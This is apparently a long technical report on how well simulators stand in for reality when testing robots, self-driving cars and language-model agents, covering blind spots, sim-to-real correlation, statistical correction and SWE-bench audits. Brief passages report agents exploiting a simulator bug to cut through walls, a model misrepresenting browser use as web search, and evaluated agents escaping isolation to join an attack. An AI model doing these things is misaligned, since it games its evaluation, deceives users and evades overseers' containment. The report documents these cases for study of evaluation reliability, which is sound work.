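The bound also limits errors in the comparison between planner and agent. Each success rate can be off by Hε, so the gap between them can be off by 2Hε, or 0.2 in the example. If the planner's plan always works in the simulator and the agent always fails, the real gap is at least 0.8 and the verdict does not change. If the plan succeeds 95% of the time in the simulator and the agent 85%, the agent may do better than the plan in reality. These conclusions require ε to hold in the states that the planner visits, which is doubtful if the search has found a flaw in the simulator's physics.

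Measuring ε is also hard. Suppose engineers worry about a fall that the simulator leaves out. By the 3/N rule, they need 30,000 real steps without a fall to show that its probability is below 0.0001 per step. Those steps make up 30 complete runs, which already show directly that the robot falls in fewer than 10% of runs. The bound adds nothing for a single policy, but it becomes useful if the measurements cover states that other policies will also visit.

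For deterministic simulators like those AIProbe assumes, the bound is often uninformative. If the simulator puts the robot at 3.000 metres and the real robot stops at 3.001 metres, the two distributions do not overlap, so ε is 1. Total variation ignores distance, even though a millimetre rarely matters. Lobel and Parr mention related work that instead bounds the distance between predicted and real states, for environments in which similar states lead to similar results. That condition fails at the edge of a barrier, where a millimetre can determine whether the robot collides.

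### Blind spots

Some simulators leave out a feature that should change the agent's decision. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A car trained there cannot tell a street with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator cannot correct this.

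A simulator state is a blind spot if the agent's action there would be unacceptable in at least one real state that looks the same to the agent. A planner limited to the simulator's states has the same problem. For example, it cannot plan to pull over for a vehicle that the simulator doesn't include.

Finding blind spots requires information from outside the simulator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues get it from an "oracle", a person or an agent with better sensors. The oracle can demonstrate the task while a program notes where the agent would have acted differently, or the agent can perform the task while the oracle interrupts unacceptable actions. A single unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but many acceptable ones do not prove that it is safe, because a situation that calls for a different action, such as an ambulance approaching, may not have come up yet.

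The program then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states that the oracle has not judged. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size. The agent asks for help whenever the classifier predicts a blind spot.

The researchers tested this in a version of Flappy Bird with copper and steel pipes, which the agent can't tell apart. Flying high is safe at steel pipes but dangerous at copper ones. The table shows the results with a lenient oracle, which flags only the more serious mistakes.

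| Source of feedback | Reward | How often the agent asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, after the oracle clears harmless differences | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, with every difference counted as a warning | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections while the agent acts | −125 | 14% |
| None; the agent always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best among the learned methods because they came from states the agent itself reached. An expert avoids danger, so its demonstrations contain few dangerous states. After the oracle had cleared the harmless differences, the agent rarely asked for help and did worse than with no feedback.

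The "real world" in this experiment was a modified copy of the game, and the oracle was a policy trained in that copy. People watching a real robot may miss mistakes that such an oracle would catch. Even with corrections, the agent scored far below one that always asked for help.

### Repeating the test with other settings

If the error is a wrong number, such as the friction of the floor, a tester can repeat the test over a range of values. Suppose the robot can deliver on time only by taking a corner with a radius of 2 metres at 3 m/s. By the formula for cornering speed, this requires a friction coefficient of at least:

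μ = v²/(gr) = 9/(9.81 × 2) ≈ 0.46

If the robot fails at friction values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the test reports an environment error at the first two and an agent error at the other three. The verdict therefore depends on the floor's friction, so someone should measure it. If the verdict were the same at all five values, an error in friction within that range would be unlikely to change it.

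But the planner may find a different plan for each friction value. A robot that cannot sense the friction needs one policy that works for all of them, so the planner has the same unfair advantage as in the two-door task. Robust planning avoids this by looking for one policy that does well under every model in a chosen set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that the choice of set needs a justification. If a cautious tester includes a friction of 0.05, almost every delivery becomes impossible and the tester will excuse nearly every robot. A range that is too narrow may leave out the real floor's friction.

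The number of tests grows quickly, since five values for each of six features give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations for every original test. The method also varies only the features the simulator already has. If the simulator models a plastic curtain as a wall, changing the friction won't correct that, and a simulator that leaves out tyre grip has no grip setting to vary.

### Repeating the test in a second simulator

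A second simulator, built by different developers, may model something that the first leaves out. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested the same pedestrian warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with one car on a straight street and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to provoke failures.

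The search found dangerous situations in both simulators, but the only consistent finding about when the system fails was that it was likely to fail when the car drove faster than 72 km/h. Borg and colleagues suggest that some of the differences between the results came from the simulators' models of movement and their ready-made sensors. They recommend using more than one simulator.

Moving this test also took considerable engineering during a two-month research visit, and it introduced a new problem. In Pro-SiVIC, the warning system at first missed about one in five messages, so the researchers ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

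*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* measured how often failures recur in three systems that keep a car in its lane, using the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. All three systems had driven 16 simpler roads without failing in any simulator. On a harder road, 70 metres long with three bends, one system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey.

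When the researchers searched for failures in a single simulator, only 47% of those they rechecked also occurred in both of the others. A failure counted only if it recurred in all five repeats in each simulator. The researchers did not recheck roads that were safe in the first simulator, so the other 53% is not an overall rate of disagreement between simulators.

When the search ran in two simulators at once, 70% of the failures it found recurred in the third. The average was much lower for searches in one simulator, but that difference could come largely from a stricter check, because those failures had to recur in both of the other simulators. If 69% of failures recurred in each of two simulators independently, only 0.69², or about 48%, would recur in both.

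The results also depended on the system under test. Failures that occurred in both BeamNG and Donkey recurred in Udacity 99% of the time for one driving system and 25% of the time for another. A pair of simulators that works well for testing one agent may therefore not suit another.

The researchers treat a failure in all three simulators as a true defect, but they did not check any of these failures on a real road. In an earlier study, *Two is Better Than One* (2023), two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures on a digital twin better than either did alone. A digital twin is a simulator built to match a particular machine, so these predictions were checked against another simulator.

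Different simulators can also have the same errors. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and model a car as a rigid body, whereas BeamNG also simulates how the car deforms. If two simulators each accept an impossible plan 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both accept it 1% of the time. If the errors come from the same engine, both could accept it close to 10% of the time.

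In a test with an oracle planner, the tester can replay the plan in the second simulator, but a failure there is hard to interpret because a small difference in acceleration can make a fixed list of moves fail even if the route is sound. Searching again in the second simulator avoids this problem but requires another full search.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose starting both simulators from the same state and running the same candidate plans in each. The tester then counts the plans that are safe only in the first simulator, which could lead the tester to blame the agent wrongly, and the plans that are safe only in the second, which could lead the tester to excuse it wrongly. The researchers present this as a recommendation, not an established method, and warn that it cannot reveal a safe plan that is missing from the candidates.

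## How well simulated results have matched real ones

Two simulators can agree and both be wrong, so researchers have also run the same agents in simulation and on real machines. The results can agree in several respects:

- Ranking: a policy that does better than another in the simulator also does better in reality.
- Rate: a policy that succeeds in 80% of simulated runs succeeds in about 80% of real ones.
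- Individual outcomes: the policy fails the same tests in the simulator and in reality.

An engineer choosing between two versions of the warehouse robot only needs the simulator to rank them correctly. To decide whether the better version is safe enough, the engineer needs the simulated failure rate to match the real one. A test with an oracle planner gives a verdict on each failure, so each simulated outcome has to match the real one.

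A simulator can match the real success rate even if it gets individual outcomes wrong. Suppose a delivery robot fails 20 of 100 deliveries in the simulator and 20 of the same 100 in the building. The success rate is 80% both times, but the number of deliveries that fail in both places could be anything from 0 to 20. If the two sets of failures are unrelated, about four will overlap, and a tester trying to explain the simulated failures would be explaining about 16 that don't happen in the building.

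### Measuring agreement

Most robot studies report the Pearson correlation between simulated scores x and real scores y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average scores, and each i is usually one policy. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It does not measure whether the rates agree, because a simulator that overrates every policy by exactly 0.3 still has a correlation of 1.

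Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, describe two other drawbacks of the Pearson correlation. It gives a simulator a lower score if the relationship between simulated and real results is not a straight line, even when the simulator ranks every policy correctly. A few lucky runs can also change it drastically when the policies perform about equally well in reality.

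They therefore propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real scores, |yᵢ − yⱼ|. If the order is right, the violation is 0. The MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation, so lower is better.

The table shows three versions of the warehouse robot and their success rates in reality and in two simulators, X and Y.

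| Version | Real | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Simulator X puts B and C in the wrong order, but their real success rates differ by only 0.05. Simulator Y puts A and B in the wrong order, and these differ by 0.40:

MMRV for X = (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 ≈ 0.03

MMRV for Y = (0.40 + 0.40 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.27

The Pearson correlation is 0.98 for X and −0.23 for Y. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks, is 0.5 for both, so it cannot distinguish a harmless mistake from a serious one. Neither correlation shows that X's estimates are 10 to 20 percentage points too low for every version.

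### Robots that learned to slide along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether the results of a navigation competition held entirely in simulation would carry over to a real robot. They used reinforcement learning to train nine agents in simulated buildings. They set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room and scanned it with a 3D camera to make a simulated copy. Each agent attempted the same 45 runs in the copy and in the real room, where the runs took the robot about 40 hours in total.

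With settings close to the competition's, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while their real success rates varied widely. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulated scores ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. An agent that drove into a wall in the simulator slid along it instead of stopping. The simulator then measured the straight line between the start and end of the slide, even if that line passed through the wall. The agents learned to use this to take shortcuts. On the real robot, a bump sensor stops the wheels on contact, so the same behaviour fails.

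Kadian and colleagues kept the agents unchanged and retuned the simulator. They tried it with and without sliding, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five. Simulated results also moved closer to real ones. The agents' average route score was 0.57 in the real room, 0.67 in the original simulator and 0.52 in the retuned one.

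These improvements may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same real runs to choose the best of 22 combinations and to measure its correlation. They made no new real runs to check it. The best combination also leaves out movement errors that the real robot makes. Kadian and colleagues suspect that leaving them out worked better because their model of those errors was wrong.

Kadian and colleagues also compared one of the agents with a reference program that had a complete map, followed walls towards the goal and never got stuck. In a larger set of simulated buildings, the program's route score was 0.46, while the agent scored 0.59 without a map. A reference program can therefore have more information than the agent and still perform worse.

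### Robot arms in reconstructed scenes

Many robot arms learn from recordings of real movements, so testers have no training simulator to reuse. Li and colleagues built simulators, called SIMPLER, to test the policies that control such arms. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed the same path as the real one. They then placed photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and matched the colours and textures of the objects and the arm to the real ones.

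The study includes about 1,500 test runs. For six policies on one of Google's robots, the average Pearson correlation over three tasks was 0.924 and the MMRV was 0.056. When the researchers randomised the simulator's appearance instead of matching it to the real scene, the figures were 0.778 and 0.143. In a task of picking up a can, less accurate settings for the arm raised the MMRV from 0.031 to 0.070 or 0.100.

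Three of the six policies were the same policy at different stages of training, including one from the very beginning. Ranking a nearly untrained policy last is easy, and a wide range of abilities makes a high correlation easier to reach. Simulated and real success rates agreed less well. In tests of opening and closing drawers, they differed by an average of 27 percentage points without visual matching and 14 with it.

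Li and colleagues provided more convincing evidence by making a prediction and then testing it on the real robot. In the simulator, a policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the arm had its original colours, but it succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one of the matched versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the researchers covered the real arm in various gift wraps, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

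The fact that one simulator predicts real results well does not mean that others will. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between scores on an existing collection of simulated tasks and results on real robots. When the researchers built simulations of the tasks the robots performed, the correlation was 0.895.

More recent work has found high correlations on larger sets of tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated results with 752 picking tasks from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96. The correlations for opening and closing objects were also positive but less certain, because fewer real results were available. *WorldComposer* (2026) tested four policies on three tasks and found a correlation of 0.91. Most of its simulated success rates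 were also close to the real ones, which is evidence of agreement on the rates themselves as well as on ranking.

### Learned world simulators

Reconstructing a scene takes work, and things such as cloth and liquids are hard to simulate with equations. A learned world simulator is a neural network trained on recorded data to predict what follows an action. Many of these simulators generate video. A test starts with a camera image of a real scene. The policy chooses an action, the network generates the images that should follow, and the policy chooses its next action based on those images.

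A simulator can produce realistic video and still be inaccurate. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plausible future may not reflect what the robot's actions would have caused. For example, the video may show the robot gripping a cup firmly when the real gripper would have missed it.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons with real hardware. The team adapted Google's video generator, Veo, to follow a two-armed robot's commands. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and the whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it had succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately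 but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

The team then tested unfamiliar conditions by editing the first image, for example to add a toy or change the tablecloth, and built matching scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would hurt performance least, a new background would hurt it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would hurt it most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, though these figures cover only four kinds of change. When the team compared five policies on unfamiliar objects, all did badly, which made them hard to rank.

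The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. In one generated video, the robot reached quickly for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

This is direct evidence that individual failures can carry over, and it comes from situations that would be dangerous to test without a simulator. But the published results are examples, and they don't include how many predicted dangers failed to occur on the real robot or how many real dangers the simulator missed. The team also shows a video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another one.

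*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports even closer agreement on ranking. It used starting images from RoboArena's real tests to generate 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each for eight policies. The average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The runs took 100 hours on one graphics processor.

GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, scored each run from 0 to 5. It was told to give credit for progress made before the video became physically inconsistent, so that the policy would not lose all credit when, for instance, an object vanished from its gripper. The result therefore depends on whether GPT-4o can tell a simulator error from a policy error.

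Learned simulators can underestimate or overestimate how often a policy succeeds. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), pretrained simulators tended to underestimate success on the real robot. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), the simulators made tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared learned simulators with a conventional physics simulator and found that they also overestimated success. Older models sometimes showed a completed grasp where the gripper had missed. According to a line fitted to their results, a policy that really succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time.

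Simulator errors that overstate success are more serious for safety than those that understate it. They would also mislead an oracle planner, because its search tends to exploit them. The correlations above come only from the actions of ordinary policies, so they may not hold for the actions a planner would choose.

Some of the evidence is also limited. *Persistent Robot World Models* compared three policies, with five real runs for each policy on each task. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be correct one time in six. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.908 on a real robot arm, but for a single policy across six tasks. This shows that the simulator can predict which tasks are harder for that policy, but doesn't test whether it can predict which policies are better.

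### Whether the same failures occur

To compare individual outcomes, a tester must start the simulated run and the real run from the same situation. *PiL-World* (2026) does this by giving both runs the same first image, instruction and policy. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark built from 2,989 recorded real runs on eight tasks. Human judges gave each simulated run 2 or 3 points if its outcome matched the real run's and 0 or 1 if it did not, choosing the higher score in each case if the video was physically consistent.

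Ma and colleagues collected simulated runs from more than 100 teams in a public competition. They conclude that a simulator's value for testing depends mainly on whether it follows the robot's actions faithfully over a long run, and less on how realistic each image looks.

Even a perfect simulator cannot match every real outcome if the real robot's results vary. If the robot succeeds in 90% of attempts, a single simulated run will match a single real run 82% of the time, and if it succeeds in half, only 50% of the time. A single match or mismatch is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a simulator is. Comparing several runs from each starting position gives a better test.

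In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont and colleagues (2020) compared simulated driving tests with real ones. They used a search program to find dangerous and safe versions of a scenario with a pedestrian, then repeated some of them on a track with a real car running Baidu's Apollo software. On the track, 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

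These shares are 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. With samples this small, the proportion of simulated passes that are unsafe on the track could be as high as 28% (a 95% upper bound). The experiment still shows why engineers need to check a simulated failure before acting on it. More than a third of the simulated failures did not recur on the track, so engineers using a planner to explain them would have been explaining failures that the real car avoided.

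In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues (2022) compared a small physical self-driving car with a simulator that closely copied the car and its track. They tested both with normal driving, corrupted camera images and images designed to fool the driving software. Some results carried over from the simulator to the car, so engineers could skip the corresponding physical tests. Others did not, despite the close match.

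### Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

If a simulator is biased, a small number of real trials can measure the bias and correct for it. The tester runs many simulations and also tests n situations both in the simulator and in reality. The corrected success rate is:

estimate = average of all extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

Suppose the warehouse robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated deliveries. In 50 further deliveries that the tester runs both ways, it succeeds in 78% of the simulated runs and 66% of the real ones:

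0.80 + (0.66 − 0.78) = 0.68

The real trials alone would give 0.66. The correction adds 0.02 because the 50 paired deliveries were slightly harder than average in the simulator. The method's estimate is correct on average no matter how biased the simulator is, as long as the tester draws the pairs and the extra simulations from the same range of situations.

But the estimate is not always more precise than one based on the 50 real trials alone. In the example, the robot failed 11 of the 50 paired deliveries in the simulator and 17 in reality. The estimate's precision depends on how many deliveries failed in both.

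- If all 11 simulated failures were also real failures, the standard error is 0.048, compared with 0.067 for the real trials alone. Reaching that precision without a simulator would take about 99 real trials.
- If only four coincide, which is about what chance would produce, the standard error is 0.089. The simulator has then made the estimate worse.

The correction gives a more precise estimate than real trials alone if at least 9 of the 11 simulated failures also occur in reality. The differences between real and simulated results must vary less than the real results do, by enough to offset the random error from the extra simulations. The correction does not help if the simulator matches the real failure rate but fails on different deliveries.

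Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, reduce this risk by giving the simulated results a weight that depends on their correlation ρ with the real ones. If the simulator is uninformative, the weight is close to zero and the estimate relies on the real trials. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is:

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of the real results

Here k is the number of extra simulations. When k is very large, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 25% and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%, and running more simulations cannot reduce it further.

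In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the unweighted correction on a real robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72 across objects. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulations, the method gave a 90% confidence interval 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The researchers calculated that the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that width than real testing alone would. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was about 20%.

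When the researchers left out one of the second policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. That position was hard in both simulation and reality, and the simulator had apparently predicted little besides its difficulty.

Their extra simulated objects also came from a different collection than the real ones, because no large set of matching real and simulated objects exists. They removed objects with no real counterpart, but the guarantee strictly requires both sets to come from the same population.

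Luo and colleagues applied their method to recordings of 138 real driving encounters at intersections, recreating each one in a simulator with the same driving software. They then simulated 781 more encounters. For the average distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and the corrected estimate was as precise as one from 807 real encounters. Such a high correlation is easier to achieve when the simulator reconstructs a recorded scene than when it predicts a new one.

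Luo and colleagues' test on a four-legged robot was much less successful. They measured how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 real trials, and the correlation between the real and simulated errors was only 0.07. They then used some of the pairs of real and simulated results to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to about 0.6. They calculate that reaching the same precision without the simulator would take 38% more real tests, but this doesn't count the pairs used to train the model. Compared with using all 200 real trials directly, the variance of the estimate fell by 6%, which is equivalent to adding about 13 trials.

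Both methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues warn that an average may hide rare but serious dangers. If none of the 50 paired deliveries ends in a crash, either in the simulator or in reality, the correction for crashes is zero, even if the simulator leaves out a common cause of crashes. By the 3/N rule, the 50 real trials then show only that the crash rate is below about 6%.

The same correction could in principle apply to an oracle planner. Engineers would take a sample of the failures that the planner attributes to the agent, carry out the planner's route for each one on the real machine, and count how often it works. This would estimate how many of those attributions are wrong, but it would not work for environment errors, because they have no planner route to test.

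### What regulators require

Regulators accept simulated evidence for automated vehicles only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is trustworthy for the purpose. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles, calls this a credibility assessment. As adopted in 2022, it covers five properties:

- capability: what the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it
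- accuracy: how well it reproduces measured data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive

The manufacturer has to document where the simulator's input data came from, compare simulated results with physical tests, and describe the remaining uncertainty. The accuracy required depends on what the simulation is for, so the regulation does not set a single minimum correlation for all simulators.

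UN Regulation 157 has applied since 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. It requires a manufacturer that uses simulation to show that the tool is suitable for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the track tests that the regulation prescribes. UN working groups have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems that also sets credibility requirements for simulated tests.

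Both sets of rules assess a simulator's credibility for a particular use, so evidence that it reproduces the vehicle's normal driving would not automatically justify using it with an oracle planner. Before blaming a crash on the road layout because a planner found no safe manoeuvre, a manufacturer would presumably need physical tests of the manoeuvres the planner ruled out, including emergency braking and swerving at the limits of tyre grip.

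## Simulated tests of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command for a computer, an entry in a booking system or a reply to a customer. Testers must supply the responses the agent would get from the computer, booking system or customer. They can run real software on an isolated machine, or use another language model to imitate the tools or the user.

### Real software and imitated tools

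In coding tests, the agent usually works on a real copy of a program's source code. Its commands actually run, so nobody has to model their effects, and the tester can restore the machine from a saved copy. Small differences in the setup can still change the results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that in SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, some checks could fail merely because of the operating system or Python version.

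Testing on such a machine avoids real consequences only if the isolation works. In 2026, developers disclosed that agents under test had reached real organisations' systems. About 700 agents from an OpenAI evaluation took part in an attack during the July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026).

Testers can't always copy a tool or safely use the real one. An airline won't share its customer database, for example, and an untested agent shouldn't move real money. ToolEmu, a system from 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to imitate the tools while researchers looked for dangerous behaviour. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would also be failures in the real world.

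Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The imitating model receives a description of each tool, the format of a valid reply, the conversation so far and a sample run. In one example, an airline agent asks for the details of a customer with the ID "nina_cho_7712":

1. The agent calls the tool "get_user_details" with this ID.
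2. The imitating model looks for the same call in the sample run and doesn't find one.
3. It collects what the conversation has already established, such as the customer's reservation.
4. It makes up the rest, including a New York address, a birth date in 1990, a credit card and a "regular" membership.
5. It returns all this in the format of the real system, so the agent cannot tell which details are invented.

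This reply does not come from a database, so if the agent asks again later, the imitating model has only the text of the conversation to keep the address consistent. The details it generates can also affect which actions count as correct. Suppose gold members may check a bag for free, but the model gives a customer who is really a gold member a status without that benefit. Charging for the bag is then correct in the test, although it would be a mistake at the real airline.

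In the reinforcement learning experiments, one model, o4-mini, simulated the tools and judged at the end whether the agent had succeeded. If it misinterpreted an airline rule, it could make the same mistake in both roles.

### Checking the imitation against real tools

Li, Inan and colleagues checked their simulated tools indirectly, by training an agent with them and measuring how well it did afterwards. The agent was a small open model, and the tasks came from OfficeBench, which uses programs such as calendars, email and spreadsheets. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed.

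| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with two programs | Tasks with three programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| With the real OfficeBench software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| With imitated software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The agent learned more from the imitation than from the real software, perhaps partly because the imitation gave more helpful error messages. In one case, the real software returned only a fixed failure message, while the imitation explained that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Such hints help in training but are a problem in a safety test, because an agent may pass only because of them, and the real software would not give them. The experiment also doesn't show how often the imitation's replies matched those of the real software.

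OpenAI compared imitated and real tool use more directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 120,000 records of the company's employees working with its coding agent. They gave a judge, based on GPT-5.4, the real continuation of a record and a simulated one in random order, and asked which was real. When the imitating model had no special help, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model:

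- the original record, so that it could repeat real replies to identical calls
- a copy of the source code from the same moment, on which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and replies
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the model imitating the tools, and the researchers had tuned the imitation against this judge over eight rounds. A different judge might spot differences that GPT-5.4 misses. A simulated reply can also look realistic and still be wrong, as can the robot videos that learned simulators generate.

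### Simulated users

Some tests need a user who answers questions and changes the request along the way. In τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, a language model plays this user. Li, Inan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the role in their experiments. They did not compare real and imitated environments for reinforcement learning on this benchmark, because even its original version depends on a simulated user. A simulated customer may be clearer or more patient than real customers, which would make the test too easy.

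Williams and colleagues test a new model on real users' conversations instead of inventing a user. They take a ChatGPT conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the two rates of misbehaviour.

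Across three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate had not changed from the previous model.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Most of the error remained, so that part came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than changes in what users asked. They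 calculated that with a perfect environment, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### Reference solutions instead of a planner

No planner can search every program a coding agent might write, so testers rely on a solution someone has already found. Each SWE-bench task comes from a real problem report for a Python program and the change a programmer made to fix it, called the gold patch. The agent receives the report and the old code, but never sees the checks used to grade its work. It passes if its change makes certain failing checks succeed without breaking others.

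The gold patch passes all the checks, so the task has a solution. But the checks often come from the same change as the gold patch, and may depend on choices that aren't in the problem report. When they do, the gold patch has the same unfair advantage as the planner that knows the result of the coin toss. A fairer reference would be a person who completed the task from the same description and code as the agent, without seeing the checks.

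In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem the engineers found. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

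| Main problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Checks require details that the description does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Checks cover features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious flaw reported | 40.6% | 56 |

One task asks for better diagrams of Python code. Its checks import a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its checks cover all three faults that the original change fixed.

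OpenAI concluded that the 82 flawed tasks were extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Many failures on them that had looked like agent errors were environment errors. The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more flawed ones.

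An agent's success on a task judged impossible is also informative. When AIProbe's planner found no plan and the agent succeeded, the planner was wrong. In SWE-bench, the agent may instead have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's checks required a new setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning referred to later versions of the program that have this setting. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their gold patches from memory.

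OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken (34.1%). After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

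Some of these flaws make a task too easy. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem engineers chose most often was incomplete checks, which let a partial solution pass. The other flawed tasks, 24.7% of the benchmark, were mostly too strict, unclear or misleading. A model that failed all of these but passed every other task would score 75.3%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 5% of the benchmark's tasks despite such a flaw. It may have guessed the missing requirement or seen the solution before, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

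A reference solution also has to work on the tester's own machines. The research organisation Epoch AI validated 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks on its own systems and runs only those. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page rates the benchmark as "flawed".

### Recognising a test

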